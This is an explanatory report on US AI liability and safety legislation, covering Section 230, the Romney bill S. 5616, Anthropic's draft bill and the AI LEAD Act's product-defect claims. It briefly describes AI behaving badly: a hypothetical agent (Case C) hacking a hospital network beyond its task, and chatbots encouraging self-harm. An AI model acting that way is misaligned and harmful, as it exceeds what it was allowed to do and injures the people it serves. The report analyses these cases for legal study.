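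The bill kept subsection (c)(2)(A), which protects companies that remove objectionable material in good faith. It removed immunity only from the "provider" of a service, so users would have kept theirs.

The claim or charge had to rest on conduct that "involves the use or provision" of generative AI by the service. This wording covers a company that provides a chatbot to the public and a social network that uses AI for its own purposes, such as sorting posts. The AI did not have to write the unlawful content or make it more harmful. A narrower bill could have removed immunity only where the AI materially contributed to what made the content unlawful, but this would have largely restated the test many courts already use.

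The definition covered any system "capable of" generating new text, images, audio or other media from prompts or other data, so a system could meet it without having generated anything in the case at hand.

The bill would have created no duty or new claim. Its sponsors announced in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023) that it would "empower" people harmed by generative AI to sue in federal or state court, but it would have done so only for people who already had a claim under another law. In Case A the companies could still have argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. If Cox is right that Section 230 never covered such output, the bill would have changed little for the family. Its main effect would have been on platforms that use AI around other people's posts, where immunity is well established.

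### The coalition letter

On December 11, 2023, ten organizations sent Senate leaders a letter opposing the bill. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, organized the letter, and the R Street Institute (2023) published it. The signatories ranged from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group.

They objected mainly to the bill's breadth. They warned that the definition could include autocomplete and perhaps grammar checkers, which many sites offer to people writing posts. They gave the example of a musician who writes libelous lyrics and uses an AI tool to produce the song. The toolmaker would lose its immunity because the claim would "involve" generative AI, even though the musician wrote every word.

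They also expected the bill to discourage AI moderation. Courts use (c)(1) to dismiss most lawsuits over moderation, and the bill would have removed that protection where a platform used generative AI. The platform would have had to rely on (c)(2)(A) and show good faith, which is hard to establish without examining evidence. They also feared that states would use the loss of immunity to censor. A 2023 Texas bill would have created civil liability for online services that let residents see information on obtaining abortion drugs. Section 230 would have blocked that law, but the federal bill would have let Texas enforce it against a service that used generative AI.

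The musician example is persuasive because it follows from the word "involves". The letter went too far in saying that almost any website would become "liable for virtually all content". Removing a defense does not make a company liable, and a court could find that AI moderation elsewhere on a site is unrelated to a particular libelous post. The letter also warned that someone who tricked ChatGPT into writing a libel could repost it with immunity while OpenAI faced a lawsuit. The user's immunity is doubtful, since the user would probably be responsible "in part" for creating the libel.

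### The exchange on the Senate floor

Two days later Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. He said it contained no regulation or new standards and would only let parents sue AI companies as they already could drug companies. He described a chatbot that had urged a journalist to leave his wife, and a man who killed himself after another chatbot asked why he hadn't done so sooner. In *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, which transcribes much of the exchange, Techdirt asks what the journalist could have sued for. The site opposed the bill, and its editor's think tank had signed the letter, but the question is fair because no ordinary tort covers advice to get divorced and the bill would not have created one.

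Cruz objected, saying that no committee had held a hearing or markup on the bill and that it was the wrong way to change Section 230. He agreed that Section 230 was too broad, but said the sex trafficking exception was a better model because it had been debated extensively and passed with only two votes against. He also worried about competition with China, and said American AI startups had attracted over $38 billion that year, more than 14 times the investment in Chinese ones.

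In reply, Hawley reminded Cruz that Cruz had once suggested opening the courts to claims against big technology companies, and asked why AI should be different. Cruz said he still supported using liability in a targeted way, but not "unleashing trial lawyers" on every AI company.

Hawley was right that the bill contained no new standards, but he did not answer the letter's objection to the words "use or provision". Blumenthal had defended the bill in June as a way to make companies responsible for "business decisions as they're developing products", but its text also covered companies that used someone else's AI product. The bill never received a committee markup, which could have narrowed that language.

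### The missing exception in the AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act creates the legal claim that the 2023 bill lacked. Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, called Section 230's protection of social media companies a "critical mistake" and said the bill would prevent a repeat with AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. The bill's text does not guarantee that result, because it never mentions Section 230.

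Section 230(c)(1) applies to federal claims as well as state ones. A defendant can still argue that it is immune unless an exception covers the new claim. Subsection (e) lists five exceptions.

| Exception | What it preserves | Does it cover an AI LEAD Act claim? |
|---|---|---|
| (e)(1) | Federal criminal law | No, the claim is civil |
| (e)(2) | Intellectual property law | No |
| (e)(3) | State law consistent with Section 230 | No, the claim is federal |
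| (e)(4) | The Electronic Communications Privacy Act and similar state laws | No |
| (e)(5) | Certain sex trafficking and prostitution cases, including a federal civil claim | No |

A defendant would point out that Congress knew how to exempt a federal civil claim from Section 230, because it did so for trafficking victims in 2018. The AI LEAD Act applies strict liability "notwithstanding" a developer's care or the lack of a contract, but that clause doesn't mention Section 230. The Act's preemption section concerns only state law. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2023 that courts might read a new AI liability law as subject to Section 230 if Congress included no exception.

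Injured people could answer that the newer law is more specific. They could argue that Congress must have wanted such cases heard, because the law's findings mention teenagers who died after a chatbot exploited them and its definition of harm includes reputational injury and emotional distress. But courts are reluctant to conclude that one statute overrides another without saying so when both can operate. Both can operate here, since most claims over a chatbot's own words could proceed without an exception to Section 230. Section 230 would not help the developer in Case C, because breaking into a hospital's network is not publishing.

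The gap matters more for systems that select other people's content. The Senate text defines an AI system to include software that uses algorithms to make recommendations, which is broad enough to cover a social media feed. Suppose the boy in Case A had never used a chatbot, and a feed had shown him videos in which other users encouraged self-harm. His family could call the feed a defective product under the AI LEAD Act. The company would reply that the videos came from its users. That defense might succeed in the Ninth Circuit and fail in the Third. The 2023 bill's exception would not have settled the matter unless the feed used generative AI. Congress could settle it by adding a sentence to the AI LEAD Act exempting claims under the Act from Section 230.

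## Safety duties enforced only by the government: the Romney framework and bill

In April 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King proposed a framework for controlling dangerous AI models without relying on lawsuits. Under it, the government would check the most advanced models before release. The four senators, joined by Democrat Maggie Hassan, turned the framework into a bill that December. The bill expired two weeks later, but in 2026 Senate leaders and the AI company Anthropic each worked on similar legislation.

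### The April 2024 framework

The senators set out the framework in a letter to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues working with him on AI. The framework dealt with four "extreme risks": that AI could help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The senators conceded that a dedicated person, especially one with some expertise, could already find much of the dangerous information online. They were more worried about a single tool that would gather it for people without expertise.

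The framework covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations that were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. This computing threshold came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of such models to report to the Commerce Department. The senators wanted a permanent law. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

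The government would have been involved at three stages:

- Hardware: Companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing power for AI would report big purchases and vet their customers, particularly foreign ones.
- Training: A developer would notify the oversight body before it started training a frontier model. It would have to build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from leaks and theft.
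- Release: The developer would need a license, and the only question would be whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks. Licenses would come in tiers. A low-risk model might qualify for open-source release, and a riskier one only for vetted customers or limited public use.

The framework would have given the government notice before a powerful model was trained, but it did not propose a power to stop the training.

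The senators offered four options for who should run the system. One was an interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks. The others were the Commerce Department, the Department of Energy and a new agency.

The framework creates no legal claim for victims. It does not mention damages or lawsuits, or set a penalty for developers that break the rules. The senators said they meant it to add to proposals on other AI risks, not replace them, so its omission of lawsuits is not an argument against allowing them.

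### How the bill would have worked

The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, S. 5616, chose the Commerce Department. A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office would have been led by an under secretary with national security experience, whom the Senate would have to confirm. The U.S. Senate text sets out the following process:

1. Within a year of enactment, the Under Secretary designs an evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It measures whether a model raises the danger above a baseline, which is what a person could do without a frontier model.
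2. The developer runs the evaluation itself and submits the findings with a written notice that it wants to release the model.
3. The Under Secretary may then open a review, which must end within 90 days of accepting the notice. The office grades the developer's results against a standard rubric and can demand more material.
4. If the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, the Under Secretary may prohibit its deployment. The developer must hear within five days of the end of the review and receive an explanation.
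5. The developer can ask for another review, which the office must prioritize and finish within 90 days. It can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision.

A developer that lost the first review, the second review and the appeal could wait up to 280 days for the government's decisions, plus the time it needed to prepare each request. The bill does not mention an appeal to a court, but the developer could probably still bring one under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agency decisions.

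In a press release from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the sponsors called the evaluation a "take-home test" and compared the process to CFIUS. The "take-home" description is accurate because the testers would work for the company that wanted to release the model. This is a weakness, since a model's score depends partly on how hard the testers try to draw out its dangerous abilities.

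### What changed from the framework

The most important change was that the bill replaced a license with a power to prohibit, so a developer could release a model unless the government acted, instead of having to wait for approval. The sponsors promised a "presumption of approval", and the bill's structure has much the same effect, although the phrase does not appear in the text.

The bill may permit more than its sponsors intended. Section 9 bars only the deployment of a model that the Under Secretary has already prohibited, and no clause makes a developer wait for the 90-day review to end. Read literally, the bill would let a developer release a model the day after submitting its results. If the developer published the weights, a prohibition three months later would come too late, because anyone could already have downloaded them. The Commerce Department could have closed this gap, since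 the bill allowed it to set timelines by regulation.

The bill also dropped the license tiers and the notice before training. The Under Secretary could prohibit a model but had no express power to approve it for vetted customers only. Moran said the sponsors had listened to the tech industry and others while drafting, which may explain some of these changes.

The bill kept other parts of the framework with changes. It added radiological risks to the original four. It would have required owners of the largest data centers to report the centers' locations, cloud providers and sellers of advanced chips to verify the identity of foreign customers, and developers to follow federal standards for cybersecurity and red-teaming.

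Two definitions limited the bill's reach. To "deploy" a model meant giving access to it outside the developer's custody, so a company could have kept using a prohibited model internally. The other definition set a fixed threshold of 10^26, so a more efficient model with the same dangerous abilities could have stayed below it. The Commerce Department would have had to consider that definition at least every two years, but could only recommend changes to Congress.

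### The penalties in section 9

Section 9 has three means of enforcement:

- The US Attorney General may seek "appropriate relief" in federal district court to enforce the Act.
- Anyone who knowingly deploys a model that the Under Secretary has prohibited faces up to 10 years in prison.
- The Under Secretary "shall issue" a fine of up to $1,000,000 a day to anyone who fails to comply with a provision of the Act or its regulations that applies to them.

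If a developer releases a frontier model without running the evaluation and takes 120 days to comply, the maximum fine is $120 million, or $1 million a day, assuming the daily cap covers all of the developer's violations together. That would be 1.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion. The fine could be far smaller, because the bill makes a fine mandatory but sets no minimum. At $50,000 a day, the developer would owe $6 million.

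Nobody would go to prison in this example, because the Under Secretary had not prohibited the model. An executive who released a model despite knowing it was prohibited would risk prison, which would deter a rich company's managers much more than a fine the company pays.

*CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), a statement from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, described the fines as penalties for "known violations". In the bill's text, only the prison term requires knowledge, so a developer that misunderstood the rules could still be fined.

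### Who would compensate the victims in Case B

In Case B, a frontier model gave the man an ability he had lacked. That is an increase over the baseline, so a good evaluation should have detected it, and the Under Secretary could then have prohibited the model.

The attack could still have happened if the office had not opened a review, the developer's testers had missed the ability, or the man had found a way around safeguards that had passed. The bill would then have done nothing for the injured or the families of the dead. Any fine would have gone to the Treasury by default, because the bill created no fund for victims. The Attorney General could have sued to enforce the Act's requirements, but the Act did not require anyone to pay compensation.

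Apart from a state tort claim, the victims would have depended on their own insurance or on Congress. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a compensation fund in the same law that limited the airlines' liability. Whether Congress creates such a fund depends on the politics at the time, and victims of a smaller attack might get nothing.

### Using a breach as evidence of negligence

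The bill neither displaced state tort law nor expressly preserved it. A later Senate proposal expressly preserved "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Although the Romney bill had no such clause, victims could probably still have sued under state law, and a violation of the federal rules could have helped their case.

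In many states, breaking a safety law is automatically negligent, or "negligence per se," if the law was meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred. Other states treat the violation only as evidence for the jury. The families in Case B could point to the bill's findings, which mention terrorists and harm to the American people. The developer would reply that Congress meant to protect national security and deliberately left enforcement to the government. Some courts are wary of basing negligence per se on a federal statute that gives victims no claim of their own.

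How much the violation helped would depend on what the developer had done:

- It released a prohibited model. The families would have a strong case, because obeying the order would have kept the model away from the man. The developer's best answer would be that he could have used another company's model instead.
- It skipped the evaluation. The families would have to prove that the test would have revealed the danger and that someone would then have blocked or fixed the model. If it would have passed, skipping the test did not cause the deaths.
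- It complied with every rule. The developer could use its compliance as evidence of reasonable care. The families could still argue that a careful company would have done more, especially if its own results were alarming and the office had simply never opened a review.

An advantage of the take-home test is that the developer would hold its own results, and the families' lawyers could demand them in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. A judge could order the lawyers to keep trade secrets confidential. The 2025 testing bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would make test results harder to obtain, because its federal tests are classified.

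### Is prevention enough?

Prevention has to come first for an attack that could kill thousands, because no developer could pay for the harm. Two arguments also support leaving enforcement entirely to the government.

One argument for leaving enforcement to the government is expertise. Judging whether a model helps someone build a weapon can require classified knowledge that neither juries nor most companies have. The bill would have brought in staff from the Department of Energy, the National Security Agency and other agencies with that knowledge.

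The other is candor, because a developer that expects victims' lawyers to read its test results has a reason to test less thoroughly or write less down. A regulator may learn more if the results cannot be used in court. But the bill did not offer developers this protection, since it left state lawsuits in place without saying whether the results could be used in them.

The Center for AI Policy argued that the bill would provide "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation", citing the 90-day deadline and the presumption of approval. Those features would have limited delays, but the claim understates the burden on developers, who would have had to meet new testing and cybersecurity standards and could have lost the right to sell a model they had spent heavily to train.

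The main objection to relying on prevention alone is that it would depend heavily on one office. Reviews were optional, so a president could have appointed an under secretary who rarely opened them, and neither state attorneys general nor victims could have enforced the Act instead. The bill authorized $50 million for the office, but Congress would have had to appropriate the money separately. The Center for AI Policy expected a team of 50 technical experts, but the bill allowed, rather than required, the office to hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules.

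Most of the office's powers also applied before release. The office could issue a prohibition only after reviewing a model that someone was seeking to deploy, and developers did not have to report incidents after release. If users found a way around a model's safeguards a month after its release, the office might not have heard about it, and the bill gave it no clear power to recall the model.

The bill limited the evaluation to weapons and cyber risks, so it would not have covered many harms, including the danger in Case A. Case C involves a cyber risk, but the baseline compares what people can do with and without a model, so it fits poorly with an agent that breaks into a hospital's network without being asked.

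These gaps are a good reason to preserve victims' right to claim compensation alongside the government's review. Congress has combined the two for nuclear power. Plants need a federal license, and under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 their operators must also carry insurance for injuries to the public, in return for a limit on their liability. A similar rule for frontier developers would have settled who pays in Case B, at least up to the limit.

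### The Senate's duty-of-care draft

Romney hoped the bill would be a "starting point for discussion". He left the Senate in January 2025, but parts of his approach reappeared the next year. A House draft called the Great American AI Act used the same 10^26 threshold and penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

In the Senate, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that might appear as early as mid-September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). It would have created a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The government could have blocked the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could have challenged that decision in federal court. These terms come from *US Senate negotiators consider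 requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), which relied on Senate aides and others close to the talks.

A few days later, Rozen (2026) added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could send government auditors to test products directly. That would have corrected a weakness of the Romney bill, which started from the developer's own results. It was still unclear which precautions would count as "reasonable". Juries normally decide that case by case, but here the commerce secretary would probably have made the first judgment.

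The reported terms do not give victims a right to sue. They might have left the victims in Case B worse off than the Romney bill would have, because the draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks. One aide gave the design of biological weapons as an example. That restriction on states might also have ended ordinary negligence suits, depending on wording the negotiators had not published.

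The senators also appeared to want different things. Cruz described a bill about biological and nuclear threats. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted the national laboratories to test for cyberattacks as well. President Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign a bill with new rules.

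No bill followed in September. Stan reported that Cruz had already canceled a markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. According to Everett and Gold, it was unclear by September 29 whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that on October 7 Thune was still working on one, without Cantwell. No text had been made public, and the committee had not held a markup.

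Cantwell released her own six-point framework that day. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, would set safety standards for frontier models, and government and outside testers would examine the models continuously, which would address the Romney bill's lack of oversight after release. The framework did not settle enforcement, though a committee aide told Roll Call it could include civil or criminal penalties. Compensation was again in a separate proposal, Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act, a draft on suing AI developers that came out the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

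### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had given to a small number of congressional offices. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). An earlier Anthropic framework had proposed a broader power, which would have let governments block any model that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

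The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators who had examined the model. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). The outside evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves.

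The table compares how the four proposals would stop a release.

| Proposal | What must be shown | Who decides first | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney framework, 2024 | The developer's safeguards are sufficient | Oversight body | Not specified |
| S. 5616, 2024 | Risks to national security are insufficiently mitigated | Under Secretary of Commerce | Seek another review or appeal to the Commerce secretary |
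| Senate draft, 2026 | The model is unsafe; exact test unpublished | The government | Challenge the decision in federal court |
| Anthropic draft, 2026 | A foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe | Federal court | Oppose the request in court |

The word "imminent" could matter a great deal in Case B. Before release, the government might be able to show that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, but would probably not know of anyone planning to use it that way. A judge could find the danger serious but not imminent. Under S. 5616, the Under Secretary would not have needed to show that an attack was imminent.

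Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended court involvement as a guard against abuse of a substantial government power. He compared it to courts' ability to act quickly against urgent workplace and chemical dangers, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that some AI disasters could not be undone, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it afterward. His argument is most convincing for models released with open weights, because no later order can recall them. Waiting for a quick court hearing would be less risky for a model that runs only on the company's servers, since the company can still switch it off.

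Cimino also said the draft preserved state common law on liability and that its threshold for blocking a model did not absolve companies of liability. The victims in Case B could therefore still sue for negligence, but they would get no new federal claim. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the criticism. Cimino promised to change its provisions on state law, but only to discuss the standard for blocking a model further.

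## Product defects: what a claimant must prove under the AI LEAD Act

The Romney bill and Anthropic's draft would have left injured people to rely on state tort law. The AI LEAD Act, which Durbin and Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, would give injured people a federal claim based on product liability, the law that holds makers and sellers liable for harm caused by defective products. A claimant could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The last is a strict liability claim, which would add the most to existing law but is also the least clearly drafted.

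### Why it matters whether software is a product

Product liability law developed around physical goods. It recognizes defects in design, manufacturing and warnings, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains. Someone injured by a defective product can often win without proving negligence, whereas someone injured by a service usually has to prove it. A company sued over a chatbot therefore has good reason to argue that it provides a service or publishes ideas.

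In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher strictly liable because the ideas in a book are not a product. It suggested in passing that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result its makers intended. A chatbot is hard to classify under this distinction because it is software whose main output is text.

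Software companies have also benefited from an implicit "liability wall", as the Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work?* calls it. Most tort claims concern harm in the physical world, and lawyers have struggled to define what a careful software developer would do.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* weakened that protection for chatbots. Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal district judge in Orlando, let the product liability claims proceed. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, she ruled that the app could be a product because the claims rested on defects in its design, not on the ideas it expressed. One alleged defect was the lack of age checks. The company argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote,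 but Conway was not prepared to decide at that early stage that their output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

Other families have used the same theory against OpenAI. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in a California court, alleging that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings. OpenAI denied responsibility. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT by getting around its safeguards, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed that November.

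*Garcia* is one trial judge's reading of Florida law, and other courts need not follow that reading. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that even in October 2026 there were few precedents on how careful AI companies must be. The AI LEAD Act would resolve part of this uncertainty by making every AI system a "covered product". A developer could not defeat a claim under the Act by calling its chatbot a service, though it could still raise a First Amendment defense.

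### What the definitions cover

Section 3 defines an AI system as software that can make or facilitate "predictions, recommendations, actions, or decisions". The software must use machine learning, statistical or symbolic models, or "other algorithmic or computational methods", which may be "dynamic or static". Almost all software uses a computational method, and much of it helps people make decisions. A spreadsheet that recommends how much stock to order probably qualifies, as does a thermostat that decides when to turn on the heat.

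The bill's broad coverage makes it hard for a developer to avoid liability on a technicality, and it includes small models, which can hurt someone as badly as large ones. But it also extends a law about chatbots to tax software and route planners, and the bill's findings don't explain why harm from those products requires a federal claim. The Romney bill had the opposite problem, because its computing threshold would have excluded most of the software people use.

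The bill also defines harm broadly. It covers physical injury and property damage, the usual harms in product liability, but adds "financial or reputational injury". State courts generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, which they leave to contract law. Under the bill, an investor who lost her savings by following a forecasting app could sue, but she would still have to prove one of the four grounds.

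The clause on mental harm lists anguish, emotional distress and "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person". It is unclear whether "highly offensive" limits all three harms or only the distortion of behavior. This would not matter to the family in Case A, because the boy was physically injured, but it might matter to a user who became emotionally dependent on a chatbot and had no physical injury.

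"Design" includes the choice of training data, the training itself, testing and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". Including unexpected behaviors is sensible because nobody writes a model's behavior line by line. Otherwise, the developer in Case C could argue that hacking was never part of its agent's design. But the definition limits design to "intended or known" characteristics and mentions unexpected behaviors as part of the "usual result" of development. A developer could argue that a behavior seen once in a million conversations is neither known nor usual. The claimant could answer that developers never know about unexpected behaviors beforehand, so this reading would leave the phrase "unexpected skills or behaviors" with little effect.

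Bexis (2025), on a drug and medical device litigation blog, pointed out that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the sponsors based the bill partly on a model product liability law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, and replaced the references to manufacturing with references to development. The omission probably matters little, because a manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item that others of the same design don't share, such as a cracked brake disc, and copies of a model are normally identical. If a server ran a corrupted copy, a user injured by it could try the strict liability claim.

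### Careless design and the safer alternative

For a careless design claim, the claimant must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system and that this failure was a proximate cause of the harm. A proximate cause is one the law considers closely enough connected to the harm to justify liability. The standard of proof for all four grounds is a preponderance of the evidence, which means the claim must be more likely true than not.

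Section 101(b) adds that the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a change the developer could have made by the time of sale or distribution that would have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks. The product must have been "not reasonably safe" without that change. The wording follows the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of product liability law published by the American Law Institute in 1998.

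In Case A, the family could propose a safeguard that detects talk of self-harm, stops the chatbot's role-play and shows a crisis line. Proof that a competing app already had one would help the family a great deal. The company might reply that the safeguard would often interrupt harmless conversations, or that it would have missed the boy's indirect wording.

A hypothetical example shows how a court might weigh such a proposal. Suppose the app has 20 million users, and the chatbot causes severe harm to 20 of them each year. The safeguard would cost $15 million a year and reduce that number to four. Each severe harm costs $10 million.

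| Annual figures | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harms | 20 | 4 |
| Cost of those harms | $200 million | $40 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $0 | $15 million |
| Total | $200 million | $55 million |

The safeguard costs $15 million, or 75 cents per user, and prevents $160 million of harm. Judge Learned Hand made this comparison a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a defendant who fails to take a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its size. Law and economics scholars apply similar reasoning to AI. For example, Herbosch looks for the liability rules with the best economic and social results in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025).

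On these figures, the company would struggle to argue that the safeguard is too expensive, because it would be worth adding even if it prevented only two harms a year, or if each harm cost $1 million. The company would do better to argue that the $15 million leaves out what users lose when the safeguard interrupts them unnecessarily. The net saving of $145 million is $7.25 for each of the 20 million users. If the interruptions cost the average user more than that in a year, the safeguard's costs would exceed its benefits.

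Besides showing that the design was unreasonable, the family must prove that it caused the boy's injury. The safeguard would have prevented 16 of the 20 harms, or 80%, so if his conversations were typical, it would more likely than not have protected him. A safeguard that prevented 8 of the 20 would still be well worth $15 million, since it would avoid $80 million of harm. But it would have prevented only 40% of the injuries, so the family would need evidence from the boy's own conversations to show that it would have protected him.

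### When the claimant needs less proof of a bad design

A claimant need not identify an alternative design if the product's design was "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the bill does not define. The Restatement's illustration is an exploding novelty cigar, which has so little value and is so dangerous that a court can find its design defective even if no safer cigar would have the same effect. An app built to encourage self-harm would clearly qualify, while an ordinary companion chatbot probably would not, since many adults find one useful. The family in Case A could still argue that offering a child a simulated romantic partner is manifestly unreasonable. Without a definition, judges could disagree about whether this exception lets a jury find a whole type of product defective.

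The bill also allows a court to infer a defect from the circumstances. The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and it must not have resulted solely from other causes. This provision suits Case C because software that collects prices does not ordinarily break into hospitals' computer systems. A jury could infer that the agent was defective even if no expert could find the fault in its weights.

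Case A is harder because the result depends on what counts as the incident. If the incident is the self-harm itself, a defect is difficult to infer, since teenagers hurt themselves for many reasons, most of them unrelated to software. But a defect is a natural explanation if the incident is a chatbot encouraging a child to hurt himself. The bill also does not specify whether a claimant who relies on this inference must still propose an alternative design. Requiring one would defeat much of the inference's purpose, because a claimant cannot easily propose a fix for a fault that nobody can identify.

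If a product violates an applicable safety statute or regulation, the court must treat it as defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. If the product complies, the court may consider this but can still find a defect. Suppose a law required companion apps to refer suicidal users to a crisis service and the app in Case A did not. The family would no longer have to prove a defect, but would still have to show that the missing referral caused the injury. An app that gave the referral and then went back to encouraging self-harm could still be defective.

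This would help claimants more reliably than the state negligence rules victims would have needed under the Romney bill. The AI LEAD Act does not limit "statute" to federal law, so a developer would also have to track state safety rules.

### Inadequate warnings and the presumption for minors

The claim for inadequate warnings is also based on reasonable care. The claimant must prove that the developer knew about the risk or should have foreseen it, given the scientific knowledge of the time, and that a reasonable warning would have reduced the risk. The warning must be one a prudent person would have given, in terms an ordinary user would understand.

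Developers do not have to warn users about risks that are "open and obvious", but the bill presumes that no risk is open and obvious to a user under 18. The presumption depends on the user's actual age, so it applies even if the user gave a false birthday at sign-up. A court would probably let the developer try to rebut the presumption, for example with a message in which the boy in Case A told a friend that the chatbot was pushing him to hurt himself.

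The presumption helps the family only on the question of whether the risk was obvious. They would still have to prove that a warning would have made a difference, which is not easy when a lonely 15-year-old trusts the chatbot more than the company's notices. A warning to his parents might have been more effective. The family could argue that a careful developer would have provided one, but the bill defines an adequate warning by what an ordinary user knows, and his parents were not users.

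The claimant must show what the developer knew or should have foreseen when the product "left the developer's control". That date is clear for a toy or for published model weights, but a chatbot on the developer's own servers never leaves its control. A court could decide that the developer must keep warning users as it learns of new dangers, or could treat each conversation or update as a separate release. The careless design claim is similarly difficult to apply, because it depends on the design "at the time of sale or distribution" and a hosted model may change every few weeks.

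### Broken promises

An express warranty is a specific promise or factual statement about a product. The bill makes a developer liable if the product did not meet an express warranty and that failure was a proximate cause of harm. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness.

If the developer's website in Case A had stated that the chatbot recognizes signs of crisis and directs users to help, the family could win on this ground no matter how careful the developer had been, because the chatbot did neither. A slogan such as "your caring friend" would support a much weaker claim, because the definition requires a "material, positive" statement and a court would probably consider the slogan too vague.

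The bill does not require the claimant to have seen the promise, only that the product's failure to conform to it caused the harm. If a product misses a crisis that its website promised it would detect, for example, that failure can harm a boy who never read the website. This rule favors claimants more than ordinary sales law, under which the promise must normally form part of the bargain. It could also discourage developers from describing their safety features, though a company that promised nothing about safety might lose customers.

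The phrase "any sample or model of a covered product" in the warranty definition needs editing. It comes from sales law, where a model is a demonstration item, but in an AI law someone could read it to mean that an AI model is itself a warranty.

### Strict liability and its missing test

The strict liability claim, in section 101(a)(4), applies if the system was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner" at the time of sale or distribution. This language comes largely from section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which the American Law Institute published in 1965.

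The bill does not explain how a court should decide whether a condition is defective under subsection (a)(4). The rules on alternative designs, inferred defects and safety regulations all refer to a claim "described in subsection (a)(1)", the careless design claim, and the bill does not clearly apply them to (a)(4). The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists defective design separately from unreasonably dangerous products, which suggests that the sponsors meant the two claims to have different tests.

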